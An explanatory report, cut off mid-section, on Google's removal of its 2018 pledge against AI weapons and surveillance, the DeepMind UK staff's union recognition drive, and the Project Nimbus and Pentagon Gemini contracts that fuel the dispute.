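# Google's dropped pledge on AI weapons and the DeepMind union drive

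## What is the dispute about, and who is in it?

Google and staff at its artificial intelligence (AI) laboratory, Google DeepMind, are in dispute over the use of AI by armed forces and for surveillance. In June 2018 Google published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and some kinds of surveillance. On 4 February 2025 the company rewrote the principles and removed the list. In May 2026 DeepMind employees in London asked Google to recognise two trade unions, and one of their demands is that Google restore the 2018 pledge. Google refused voluntary recognition but agreed to talks, and in early December 2026 the staff were expecting a ballot.

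Two contracts make the argument over wording urgent. Google and Amazon supply cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government under Project Nimbus, which is worth $1.2 billion. An April 2026 agreement lets the US defence department use Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the employees behind the union bid want both the Israeli military and the Pentagon to lose access to Google's AI, which goes further than restoring the old pledge.

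### Google and DeepMind

Google, whose chief executive is Sundar Pichai, belongs to the holding company Alphabet. DeepMind began as a London start-up under Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. Google bought it in January 2014 and merged it with Google Brain, the company's other AI research team, in 2023. DeepMind still has its headquarters in London and has about a dozen more offices across North America and Europe, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*.

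Google's Cloud business sells the models that DeepMind builds. TIME reported in August 2024 that Google had bundled DeepMind technology into its Cloud software and sold it to governments and militaries, including Israel's defence ministry. One DeepMind employee told the magazine that military work "isn't really our decision any more". A limit that binds only DeepMind's researchers would therefore not, by itself, stop Cloud from selling their technology to militaries.

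In August 2026, Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive and became chairman. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over daily operations from Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, and reports directly to Pichai. *Behind the exit of DeepMind's CEO* (Nolan, 2026) reports that three DeepMind engineers said they saw power moving from London to California. A Google spokesperson disputed this, saying that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London and that the laboratory would keep its research autonomy. Whichever account is right, the staff are asking for something that the head of DeepMind probably could not grant without Pichai.

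### The staff and their unions

The union claim covers DeepMind's UK staff, a fraction of the roughly 7,000 people Google employs in the country. Nolan put their number at about 1,000 in May 2026, while *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) put it at 1,200 in December. Not all of them do work related to warfare. In a statement published by ZNetwork, union members at the laboratory mentioned colleagues who apply AI to predicting extreme weather, and wrote that many of them had joined DeepMind because they believed in its stated mission of benefiting humanity.

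Two unions are acting together for these employees. One is the Communication Workers Union (CWU), which DeepMind employees join through its technology branch, United Tech and Allied Workers (UTAW). The other is Unite the Union, one of the largest unions in Britain, with members in many industries. In the vote before the May request, 98% of voters backed it, but only CWU members at DeepMind took part. Google's reply that there had been "no vote to unionize" is accurate in the sense that the workforce as a whole had not voted.

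In August 2024, before Google dropped its weapons pledge, the unions launched a joint campaign to represent the company's UK employees generally. Unite's *Campaign for union recognition at Google launched* gave ordinary workplace reasons for it, namely the mass layoffs of 2023, repeated reorganisations, pay, and the handling of discipline and grievances. The accompanying petition asked for bargaining over pay, hours and holidays. By November 2025 the two unions had also taken an application concerning Google UK to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC), the public body that decides such claims, according to the CAC's *CAC Outcome* (2025). The ethical demands were therefore added to an existing campaign, although the Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) traces the DeepMind drive itself to the commitments Google abandoned in 2025.

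A third union, Prospect, is now recruiting too, though it is not a party to the DeepMind claim. On 2 November, Stan (2026) reported in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* that Google had agreed to let Prospect into its UK offices after a new law gave unions a right to enter workplaces.

### What DeepMind's founders secured in 2014

Some of the staff's sense of a broken promise goes back further than 2018. TIME reported in 2024 that when Google acquired the laboratory, DeepMind's leaders "extracted a major promise" that their technology would never serve military or surveillance purposes. That account cited no document for the promise. In April 2025, the introduction to a TIME interview, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, described the promise as covering "military or weapons purposes" and said it "is no more".

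Reports from the time of the sale are less specific. The Guardian's 2014 article, preserved in News Sniffer, an archive of changes to news stories, said Google would set up an ethics board to prevent abuse of the technology. The Guardian took this from unnamed people who had spoken to The Information, a technology news outlet. Outsiders did not know what the board was for. Within days of the sale, the philosophers Lin and Selinger (2014) asked in *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board* what worried DeepMind so much that it had insisted on one. They pointed out that Google had just bought several robotics companies, including one with US military contracts, but they could only guess at a connection.

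Google and DeepMind do seem to have had some kind of written contract. Hal Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* (2019), a long account of the acquisition in The Economist's magazine 1843, put the price at $600 million. According to 9to5Google's summary, it also reported, based on one person familiar with the transaction, that the two companies signed an "Ethics and Safety Review Agreement" in the year before the deal closed. The agreement was reportedly meant to stop Google from taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property on its own. It also reportedly gave an ethics board control over any artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's, that DeepMind might build, but the summary does not mention military use.

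The military condition is credibly reported but not confirmed as a term of the sale. TIME, which has covered these contracts closely, has stated the condition twice without qualification. An ethics board and a signed agreement are also consistent with the founders having asked for limits. But the evidence for a ban on military use specifically consists of journalists' accounts from a decade later. Without the agreement's text, outsiders can't tell what any such ban covered, how long it was meant to last or what would have happened if Google broke it.

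Its later history is better documented. According to TIME, the ethics board met once, and Google's company-wide AI principles soon replaced it. DeepMind's leaders tried to win more autonomy in 2021 and failed. The 2018 principles were narrower than the reported condition. They ruled out weapons and certain surveillance but left Google free to sell other AI services to military customers. If TIME is right about 2014, DeepMind's staff had already lost a broad restriction before Google withdrew the narrower one in 2025.

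### Project Maven and the 2018 protest

The 2018 pledge came out of an employee revolt at Google over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse military drone video that people would otherwise have to watch. Google developed AI technology for the programme under contract. The software examined images and did not fire weapons, but many employees did not want the company involved in this kind of military work.

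In April 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition calling on Pichai to cancel the partnership. Some resigned in May, but it is unclear how many. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reported dozens, while Nolan, writing in 2026, reported several. In early June a Google executive told staff that the company would not renew the contract.

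Google let the contract run out instead of cancelling it, which was less than the petitioners had asked for. The Associated Press reported that the contract would expire at the end of 2019 and that Google expected to discuss with the Pentagon how to meet its remaining obligations without violating its new principles. Pichai published those principles on 7 June 2018, within days of the decision on Maven. He said Google would continue other work with armed forces, in areas such as cybersecurity, training, veterans' health care, and search and rescue.

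The employees had changed Google's position on a defence contract without a union or any legal right to be consulted about it. Peter Asaro of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which campaigns against autonomous weapons, attributed this to Google's concern for its public image. He told AP at the time that Google's business depends on people trusting it with their data. Eight years later, a DeepMind researcher described the same mechanism to Nolan. The researcher thought staff leverage had never been very direct, but worked by "making the cost to continue these controversial projects high enough" that they were no longer worth it.

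Current and former employees told Nolan that layoffs, cost-cutting and heavy spending on AI had since weakened their leverage. Employee pressure also affects only one supplier at a time. Maven continued after Google left, and Computer Weekly noted reports that the US military has used it for targeting in the war with Iran. A promise from Google can determine what its own staff help to build, which is a large part of what the DeepMind employees are asking for, but it cannot by itself stop a military from buying similar technology elsewhere.

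The employees' protest won a statement of policy but no means of enforcing it, and the company kept the power to rewrite it. AP observed that Pichai did not specify how Google or Alphabet would be accountable for following the principles, beyond making them public.

### How a union agreement differs from a company principle

A trade union is an organisation that workers join and pay for so that they can deal with their employer together. Anyone at DeepMind can join one without Google's permission, but the union needs recognition to negotiate with management. The TUC, the federation of British unions, defines recognition as the employer's acknowledgement that a union has the right to represent its members, negotiate for them, or both.

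Recognition applies to a defined group of workers, called the bargaining unit. The unit might be everyone at a site or only the technicians. Here the unions propose DeepMind's UK staff. Negotiating on behalf of the whole unit is called collective bargaining, and any deal the two sides reach, such as a pay rise, is a collective agreement.

An employer can recognise a union voluntarily. Acas, the public conciliation service, helps the two sides reach agreement, and can check how many workers are union members or run a ballot. If they can't agree, the union can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC), an independent tribunal that can impose recognition where a majority of the workers want it.

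What the union may bargain about depends on how it is recognised. In a voluntary arrangement, the employer and the union choose the subjects, which are usually things like pay, holiday and working hours, according to the government's guidance for employers, *Working with trade unions*. When the CAC imposes recognition, the right to bargain covers pay, hours and holidays, according to *Statutory Recognition*, the official guide for applications made since 30 October 2026. Weapons and surveillance are not on that list. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind's management already relies on this point to argue that staff may negotiate over holiday pay and hours but not over which contracts and technologies they work on. The employees could therefore win their ballot and still have no legal right to bargain over the 2018 pledge.

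They are still trying because of how the pledge ended. Google wrote, interpreted and revised the 2018 principles without needing anyone else's consent. Employees who had joined the company or stayed because of the pledge had no standing to object when Google dropped it. If the same words had been in a collective agreement in February 2025, Google would have had to reopen the matter with the union or openly break its word to an organisation able to organise a strike. The limit would not have been permanent, since employers do renegotiate and abandon agreements, but Google could not have removed it simply by editing a web page.

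The reported 2014 condition also had a second party, which is a reason for some caution. DeepMind's founders negotiated it while they still had a company to sell. After the sale they worked for Google, and the promise depended on how hard they could press their own employer. A union has the advantage of remaining a separate organisation after it signs an agreement, but it is much less certain that one could get Google to sign an agreement about the uses of AI.

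### Timeline

- January 2014: Google buys DeepMind, reportedly after promising to keep its technology out of military use.
- April to June 2018: Employees protest against Project Maven; Google decides not to renew the contract and publishes the 2018 pledge.
- August 2024: Unite and UTAW launch a joint campaign for recognition at Google UK.
- 4 February 2025: Google removes the 2018 pledge from its AI principles.
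- April 2026: Google agrees to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks.
- Early May 2026: CWU and Unite ask Google to recognise them for DeepMind's UK staff.
- 19 May 2026: Google rejects voluntary recognition and offers talks through Acas.
- December 2026: DeepMind's London staff await a ballot on recognition.

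## What did the 2018 pledge forbid, and what replaced it in 2025?

The 2018 pledge listed four kinds of AI application that Google would not design or deploy. When the company rewrote its principles in February 2025, it dropped the items on weapons and surveillance without replacing them. The new principles still mention international law and human rights, but in weaker wording. The remaining item, on "overall harm", had always worked more like a cost-benefit test than a ban, and it is now the main test.

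Pichai announced the pledge in *AI at Google* (2018), which first set out seven objectives for AI, such as safety, privacy and accountability to people. He called the principles "concrete standards" that would govern research and affect business decisions, but he also promised a "willingness to adapt our approach as we learn over time". In a later version, *AI Principles*, Google added a warning that the list of exclusions "may evolve".

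### The four exclusions

The item on weapons covered weapons, as well as other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people". Google defined none of these terms, and the item's scope depends heavily on each of them.

Because of the word "principal", the pledge banned a technology with several uses only if its main use was harming people. An image classifier sold mostly to farmers would have been allowed even if an army bought it too. Within days, Irina Raicu, an ethicist quoted in Santa Clara University's *Google CEO* (2018), noted that even a military might repurpose AI developed for something else, and asked what a developer still owes the world after releasing its product. The word "implementation" partly addresses this problem, because it extends the ban to technology designed for harmless purposes but used mainly for violence.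 But Google could apply that part only if it knew how its customers used the technology.

"Directly facilitate" is harder to pin down. It clearly covers software that steers a missile towards a person, but not an army's payroll system. It may or may not cover software that picks out vehicles in drone video, which an analyst studies and an officer may later act on. "Injury to people" leaves out damage to buildings, equipment and computer networks, such as an attack that disables an empty radar station.

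It is unclear whether these qualifications applied to weapons. The pledge can be read as ruling out all weapons, plus any other technology meant mainly to hurt people. It may instead have ruled out only weapons meant mainly to hurt people, which would allow a system that shoots down unmanned drones. Pichai's statement just below the list, that Google was "not developing AI for use in weapons", supports the broader reading. Kelleher, reporting on the day of publication, described the ban as covering "many kinds of weapons" and called the pledge vague.

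Google excluded technologies that "gather or use information for surveillance violating internationally accepted norms", which covered tools for analysing data as well as tools for collecting it. Google did not list the norms, and governments disagree about them. According to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025), European Union law bans live facial recognition in public places, with very narrow exceptions, while the authorities in Xinjiang use facial recognition to track Uyghur Muslims in real time. A Google reviewer would have had to decide whose practice counted as accepted. The ban could also have loosened without any edit by Google, if enough governments had adopted a practice once considered unacceptable.

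The item on law excluded technologies "whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". It mentioned only "purpose", while the weapons item also mentioned "implementation", so it would not have covered a tool built for a lawful purpose and then used unlawfully. It also would not have covered anything on which international law is unsettled. The important case is lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. In 2018 DeepMind and Hassabis signed a separate pledge, organised by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, not to take part in developing or using them. The signatories called for laws against such weapons and described those laws as "currently being absent". If they were right, Google's promise to respect international law could not by itself have kept it out of autonomous weapons, and it would have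 needed the weapons item to do so.

Finally, Google excluded technologies that "cause or are likely to cause overall harm". Where there was a material risk of harm, it would proceed only if the benefits substantially outweighed the risks, and with safety constraints. An application could therefore seriously harm some people and still be allowed if Google believed that its overall benefits were large enough.

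### The military work that the pledge allowed

The 2018 pledge ruled out a certain kind of product but allowed Google to work with armed forces. Besides the cybersecurity, training, health care and rescue work already mentioned, Pichai listed military recruitment as an acceptable area, and he wrote that Google would "actively look for more ways" to help. Better recruitment helps an army fight, so the pledge allowed Google to make a military more effective.

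The promise also applied to what Google itself would "design or deploy". On a literal reading, a customer that rents computing power or a general AI model and builds its own targeting system has done both the designing and the deploying. Pichai's seventh objective listed four factors for judging technologies with many uses: their primary purpose and likely use, whether they were unique or generally available, the scale of their effects, and whether Google was supplying general-purpose tools, integrating them for a customer or developing something custom. Those factors would also have made an off-the-shelf tool easier to approve than one made to order.

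### What changed in February 2025

Google announced the new principles in *Responsible AI* (2025), a post by Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president. The post began with an annual progress report and an updated safety framework for advanced models. Hassabis and Manyika then wrote that Google was "updating" its principles to focus on three tenets: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. They did not mention that Google had removed the list of exclusions. When AFP asked about the removal, a spokesperson referred the agency to the same post, according to The Star's *Google pledge against using AI for weapons vanishes* (2025).

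The table compares the 2018 text with Google's *Our AI Principles*, the page that replaced it, and notes where a subject appears only in one of the accompanying posts.

| Subject | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Google will not design or deploy them, or other technology meant mainly to injure people | No mention |
| Surveillance | Google will not design or deploy tools for surveillance that violates accepted norms | No mention |
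| International law and human rights | Google will not design or deploy technology whose purpose contravenes them | Google will use oversight and due diligence to "align with" them, and with user goals and social responsibility |
| Benefits and risks | Benefits must substantially outweigh risks, and the other exclusions apply as well | Likely benefits must substantially outweigh foreseeable risks |
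| Human control | "Appropriate human direction and control" | "Appropriate human oversight" |
| Custom or general-purpose work | One of four factors in judging a use | Only in the post, as something Google will take into account |
| National security | The post lists acceptable military work | Only in the post, as something AI should support |

The wording on law attracted much of the criticism. NYU Stern's centre called the new reference to human rights "almost meaningless", and the change in wording gives that criticism some support. The 2018 pledge ruled out technologies whose purpose conflicted with human rights, whereas the 2025 principles list human rights as one of three things that Google's procedures should align with, alongside "user goals", and don't say which prevails if the two conflict. Manyika and Hassabis made a firmer commitment in their post, writing that Google's work would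 "stay consistent with" widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. The new wording is also broader in that it isn't limited to a technology's purpose, so a conscientious reviewer could use it to object to how a customer uses a lawful product.

Less of the 2025 principles is new than Google's announcement suggests. The comparison of benefits and risks comes almost word for word from 2018, when it appeared in both the first objective and the exclusion on overall harm. The question of whether work is custom or general-purpose also dates from 2018. Google added a positive case for national security work, but made it in a blog post rather than in the principles. The principles page does not contain the words "military", "weapon" or "surveillance".

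In a letter to Pichai published by Senator Markey's office (2025), US senators Edward Markey, Jeffrey Merkley and Peter Welch complained that the new language gave no guidelines on what technology Google would or would not develop. They went through the old exclusions and asked whether Google was now working on anything that fell under them. They also asked whether it would consult workers, experts and affected communities before starting AI work that conflicted with the 2018 principles.

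### One request under each text

Suppose the defence ministry of a democracy at war asks Google for a custom version of an image model that finds soldiers and vehicles in drone video and sends artillery officers a ranked list of targets. An officer approves every strike.

A reviewer applying the 2018 text has to ask what the system is for. The list exists so that gunners can fire at what is on it. The ban covered facilitating injury as well as causing it, and it is hard to think of more direct help short of firing the weapon. The reviewer should therefore refuse, even if Google argues that the officer causes the injury and the software only informs him. Neither the justice of the war nor evidence that the software reduces mistaken strikes would change that, because the weapons item had no exception for good causes.

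Under the 2025 text, all of that counts. The reviewer can weigh the defence of a democracy and the civilian lives that might be saved against misidentified targets, later misuse and the spread of the technology. The officer's approval helps satisfy the requirement for human oversight. The custom engineering calls for extra thought, but Manyika and Hassabis did not say it should lead to a refusal. Two reviewers could follow the principles and still disagree on whether to approve the project.

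Now suppose the ministry buys ordinary access to Gemini, and its own engineers use it to build the same target list. Gemini's principal purpose is not to injure people, and Google has designed no targeting system. Under the 2018 text, a reviewer could object only by citing the word "implementation", and only if the ministry had disclosed its plans. Under the 2025 text, approval is also likely, since the technology is general-purpose and widely available. The two texts therefore differ most on custom military engineering and much less on general access. Google says it now sells general access. In April 2026 a spokesperson quoted in Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* defended "providing API access to our commercial models", which lets a customer's software use them, as a responsible way to support national security.

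A ban on categories will sometimes block a project that would have done more good than harm, and people will argue over its definitions. But employees and outsiders can check a finished project against it, and the company can't make an exception without visibly breaking its word. Weighing each case avoids crude refusals, but the outcome then depends on who decides, what they know and what they stand to gain.

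In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), Alex Turner, a research scientist who left DeepMind in June 2026 over its military work, objects to weighing benefits against harms. He argues that a principle is a commitment made in advance so that you can't reason your way out of it later, and that nobody can violate a rule of "I'll decide when I see it". He also argues that if a customer may use a model for any lawful purpose and need not report back, Google can't compare benefits with harms because it doesn't know what either will be. Any weighing happens once, at signing, without most of the relevant facts. The logic seems right to me, though the same ignorance would have weakened the 2018 "implementation" test.

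Google can still refuse a project after weighing it. Turner quotes a Bloomberg report that in February 2026 Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, although its proposal had been among the successful ones. It withdrew after an internal ethics review but officially cited a lack of "resourcing". In 2018, by Turner's account, the exclusions led Google to drop its bid for a $10 billion contract. Employees could predict a refusal under the old list, but the drone decision set no public precedent for the next request.

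Hassabis told Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military*, that "nothing's changed about our principles", and that they had always come down to benefits substantially outweighing the risk of harm. Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) likewise calls that comparison "core" to the principles. The comparison was there from the start, but in 2018 a project also had to stay outside the exclusions, and Google has removed the exclusions on weapons and surveillance. Turner, in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, points out that Hassabis had himself announced the changes, and concludes that his announcement and his denial cannot both be true.

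### General-purpose AI

Manyika and Hassabis argued that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a technology as pervasive as mobile phones, and that countless organisations build applications on it. Hassabis said in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025) that Chinese, Western and open-source models were all available and that much of the technology had become a commodity, which would imply that a military would lose very little if Google refused to supply it.

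The spread of general models weakens a test based on purpose, since a hospital and an army may buy the same product, but a company can still set limits. The 2018 list restricted applications, and Pichai already acknowledged in the same post that many technologies have multiple uses. Google could have kept the exclusions for custom work and written limits on use into its contracts for everything else.

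Hassabis's own examples also fit the old pledge, so they don't explain why the weapons item had to be removed. He told Perrigo that Google's bespoke work would concentrate on areas where it was the best in the world, such as cyber defence and biosecurity. The 2018 post expressly permitted cybersecurity work for the military, and its exclusions did not bar defending people against biological attack.

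### Democracies and national security

The post argued that democracies should lead in AI amid global competition, and that companies and governments with shared values should build AI that "supports national security". Hassabis went further, telling Axios that Western democratic values were under threat and that Google was "duty bound" to help where it was uniquely able to. Google has continued to make this argument. The Verge's *Google defends allowing US military use of AI for classified operations* (2026), citing the Financial Times, quotes a memo in which Kent Walker, Alphabet's president of global affairs, told staff that staying engaged with governments "will help democracies benefit from responsible technologies".

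Turner grants the whole premise, including that authoritarian states will win if the United States falls behind, but argues that Google could still supply some military uses and refuse others. He drafted terms that would have allowed missile defence while requiring human control over each use of force against people. Manyika and Hassabis did not make the good counterargument that democracies need weapons as well as cybersecurity, and that somebody has to build them. They defended national security work in general, much of which the 2018 pledge already allowed. The revised principles also do not bar sales to non-democracies.

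Some critics suspect commercial motives. A Business Standard column cites William Fitzgerald, a former member of Google's policy team, as saying that the company had been under intense pressure for years to win military contracts. He recalled a senior Pentagon official visiting Google's cloud headquarters in 2017, while staff there were preparing infrastructure for top-secret work. This predated the pledge, so recent geopolitics alone can't explain Google's interest in military business. *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) places the change among other policy reversals at large technology companies around the start of President Trump's second term. The timing is suggestive but doesn't establish why Google acted.

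Margaret Mitchell, who once co-led Google's ethical AI team, told the same reporters that Google would probably now work on "deploying technology directly that can kill people". The revised principles permit that if the benefits outweigh the risks. Hassabis told Axios that he still opposed lethal autonomous weapons, but noted that some countries were building them. The principles no longer contain a rule against such weapons.

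### Shared standards

Manyika and Hassabis also pointed to common standards that had appeared since 2018. They named frameworks from the G7 and the International Organization for Standardization, and said that Google now based its progress report on a risk framework from NIST, the US standards institute. The report describes that framework as governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk. A company could do all four while building a weapon. The European Union's AI Act is more restrictive, but it excludes military applications, as NYU Stern's centre notes. The laws of war still govern any use of force, and they require armies to distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid excessive harm to civilians. The centre doubts that current AI models can reliably meet those requirements.

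Hassabis has sounded less confident about shared rules than he did in the post he co-signed. Within days of it he told Axios that rules for AI work only when most nations agree to them, and that agreement was getting harder. In July 2026 he called for a new institution to set standards (Deutscher, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*). *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age* describes the proposal as a US body similar to FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. On 4 December 2026 King Charles presented principles developed with Google DeepMind and other companies. According to AsiaOne's *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026), they centre on human responsibility and accountability. A reviewer could not use principles this general to decide what to do with the artillery request.

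### The principles since 2025

Google does not appear to have restored any of the exclusions. A May 2025 PDF of the revised principles, also titled *AI Principles*, differs only slightly from that December's web page, and none of the differences concern military use. Google's *Progress Report* (2026), published in February, refers to the 2025 update and announces no further one. ConductAtlas, an automated tracker of company policies, still showed the opening principle unchanged in October, though this is weak evidence.

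With the exclusions gone, more depends on the people who apply the principles. Hassabis told Axios in 2025 that he was "very comfortable" that Google had the right committees and senior people for difficult trade-offs. The 2026 report describes expert reviews before Google launches a model or product, and a council of senior managers and Alphabet directors that advises on the long-term risks of AGI. Selling an existing model to a new military customer is a separate decision from launching it. In August 2026, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, Google moved its 90-person AI responsibility team from DeepMind to global affairs, the department whose president had defended the Pentagon agreement to staff that spring.

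## Which military uses do staff object to, and would the old pledge have barred them?

The DeepMind employees behind the union bid object to almost any use of Google's AI by the Israeli or US military, including for office work. One told Computer Weekly that leaders had repeatedly described the uses as administrative, but that even administrative uses made what the employee called a genocide "cheaper, faster and more efficient". Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned in October 2026 over Google's contracts with both countries, as Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. Google staff have also raised narrower worries, chiefly that the Pentagon will use Gemini for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of US citizens.

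The 2018 pledge covered only the narrower staff worries. Its exclusions on weapons and surveillance would have barred some of the work that the three disputed arrangements allow, but probably would not have barred any of the arrangements outright.

### Project Nimbus

Google and Amazon won the Nimbus contract in 2021, while the pledge was in force. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that they agreed to build data centres in Israel and provide cloud storage to public bodies. The Israeli finance ministry announced at the time that the customers would include the defence establishment. The two companies share the contract's $1.2 billion, but Google expected its Israeli data centre to earn $3.3 billion between 2023 and 2027, including sales to banks and private companies, according to an internal estimate cited in The Intercept's *Google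 Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025).

Google supplies AI as well as storage. In 2022 The Intercept reported that the company had made its full suite of cloud AI tools available to Israeli state customers, including the defence ministry. Israel Aerospace Industries, a state-owned weapons maker, also buys cloud services through Nimbus because the government requires it and certain other bodies to do so. According to an extract kept by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, the others include the central bank, the airports authority and a body that expands settlements in the West Bank.

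Google's staff knew before they bid on Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with Israel, that they would have little control over how the service was used. The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024) quotes a December 2020 email in which a company lawyer, Edward du Boulay, warned executives that Google would have to accept a "non negotiable contract on terms favourable to the government", which the government could change unilaterally. A month later, Google staff wrote in a risk assessment that the company would have "very limited visibility" into how Israel used the service. Google could not restrict what the defence ministry or Shin Bet, the domestic intelligence agency, moved onto its cloud. The staff warned that Israel's use of the service might violate human rights in the West Bank. Business for Social Responsibility, a consultancy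 Google had hired to vet the deal, recommended withholding AI and machine learning from the Israeli military.

The contract was much as they had predicted. In its published overview, the Israeli government says that "adjusted" terms of service replace the suppliers' own, and that it "may make any use of any service" in their catalogues. The adjusted terms are confidential. In 2025 journalists from The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call obtained a finalised version of the contract. Their investigation, republished by The Wire, found that Google and Amazon may not restrict Israel's use of their products, even when that use breaches their terms of service. The companies also cannot suspend Israel's access, according to a further extract at the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. They also agreed to send Israel signals hidden in payments whenever they had handed its data to a foreign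 court or investigator. Both companies deny evading any legal obligation.

According to The Intercept, Google says publicly that Nimbus is not meant for classified or very sensitive work, or for military work connected with weapons or intelligence, and that its Terms of Service and Acceptable Use Policy apply. The standard terms prohibit uses that can cause death or serious injury, but the contract documents indicate that those terms don't govern Nimbus. The Acceptable Use Policy seems to be a weak substitute. In a second internal report, written after Google won the contract, staff treated the policy as a rule against things like computer viruses and sexual imagery, and thought a government was unlikely to break it.

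The statement about classified work may be accurate but leave out a lot. According to the same internal reports, Nimbus was to cover unclassified work for the defence ministry and Shin Bet, while a separate contract, code-named Natrolite, would cover classified work. Google did not answer when The Intercept asked whether it takes part in Natrolite.

There is much less evidence about how Israel has used Google's services than about the contract. In 2024 TIME's *Google Workers Revolt Over $1.2 Billion Contract With Israel* found no evidence that anyone had used Google's or Amazon's technology in killing civilians. The Washington Post later reported that Google employees had rushed to give the Israeli military more access to AI tools in the weeks after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. One warned that the defence ministry might otherwise turn to Amazon. This shows that the military wanted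 Google's AI and that Google wanted the business, but it doesn't show how the military used the tools.

Reports about the other large cloud companies are more detailed. Perspektif's *İsrail’in Filistinlileri İzlemek İçin Amazon’un Bulut Sistemini Kullandığı Ortaya Çıktı* (2026) relates that in November 2026 The Guardian published documents showing that the Israeli army had put 3.5 million photographs on Amazon's cloud to track Palestinians by facial recognition. Microsoft, which also has contracts with Israel, opened an inquiry in August 2025 after reports that its cloud held phone-call data from mass surveillance of Palestinians. A month later it cut off a unit of the defence ministry from some services, citing its terms of service. These cases are not evidence against Google, but they show that ordinary cloud storage can support mass surveillance. If the leaked Nimbus contract is accurate,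 its terms would have prevented Google from cutting off services as Microsoft did.

### The drone footage allegation

The most specific claim about Israeli use of Google's AI is in a complaint that a former Google employee filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission in August 2025. The Washington Post's *Google helped Israeli military contractor with AI, whistleblower alleges* (2026) describes the complaint and the internal documents that came with it.

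According to those documents, someone with an Israel Defense Forces email address asked Google's cloud division for help in July 2024. Gemini was sometimes failing to analyse aerial video, and the customer wanted it to identify drones, armoured vehicles and soldiers more reliably. The name on the request matched that of an employee of CloudEx, an Israeli technology firm that the complainant describes as a military contractor. Google staff made suggestions and ran internal tests. After several messages, the customer told them the problem had resolved itself.

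The complainant alleges that this broke the weapons and surveillance exclusions, and that Google misled investors by publishing a policy it did not follow. Google denies breaking its principles. A spokesperson said that staff had answered a general question with standard help-desk information, and that the account spent less than "a couple hundred dollars" a month on AI products, too little for any meaningful use.

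In its answer, Google accepts that the exchange took place, so the dispute is about its significance. The argument from spending isn't very strong. The Post notes that Google's video-analysis service tracks objects free for the first 1,000 minutes and then charges 15 cents a minute, so $200 would pay for about 39 hours of footage a month, including the free allowance. That service isn't Gemini, so the figure is only a rough guide, but that much footage would be enough for a serious trial. The pledge also had no exemption for small accounts.

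A bigger gap in the complainant's case is the purpose of the footage, which the complaint ties to operations in Gaza without citing specific evidence. Software that recognises soldiers and armoured vehicles could help an army choose targets, but it could also help guard a base or review an exercise. CloudEx and the Israeli military did not respond to the Post. It is also unclear whether the account belonged to Nimbus.

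### Gemini on GenAI.mil

In December 2025 the Pentagon announced that Gemini would be the first AI model on GenAI.mil, a new platform for its employees. Google supplies a version called Gemini for Government. The work falls under a $200 million contract, according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*, and runs on unclassified systems. The Next Web puts the number of personnel covered at three million. A July 2026 Nextgov headline, linked from Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026), put the number of people using the platform at almost 1.7 million and mentioned plans to add more models.

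These figures measure access to Gemini, not what people ask it to do. The reports on Google's contract also don't set out the conditions that applied to unclassified use before April 2026. With so many users, much of the activity is presumably routine drafting and summarising. But unclassified work isn't necessarily harmless, since a good deal of military planning and logistics is unclassified too. The difference between office work and military planning would hardly matter to the employee who objected to administrative help for Israel.

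### The classified Pentagon agreement

Google extended that $200 million contract to classified networks on 27 April 2026. Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reports that Google signed at 4 p.m., while researchers at the company were protesting the deal. The amendment lets the Pentagon's own software call Google's models. According to eWeek, the military uses classified networks for work such as mission planning and weapons targeting.

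Most of what outsiders know about the contract's wording comes from a report by The Information, which other outlets relayed. The contract allows the Pentagon to use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose". Under the wording quoted by The Next Web, Gemini "is not intended for, and should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the United States or autonomous weapons, including target selection, "without appropriate human oversight and control".

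Each part of that sentence is weaker than it looks. It uses "should not", which reads as advice, where a lawyer drafting a prohibition would normally write "shall not" or "must not". The oversight condition lets Gemini help select targets if a human supervises it "appropriately", a word the quoted text does not define. The sentence can also be read as allowing mass surveillance of Americans with enough supervision. It does not mention surveillance of foreigners, whereas the 2018 exclusion made no distinction by nationality.

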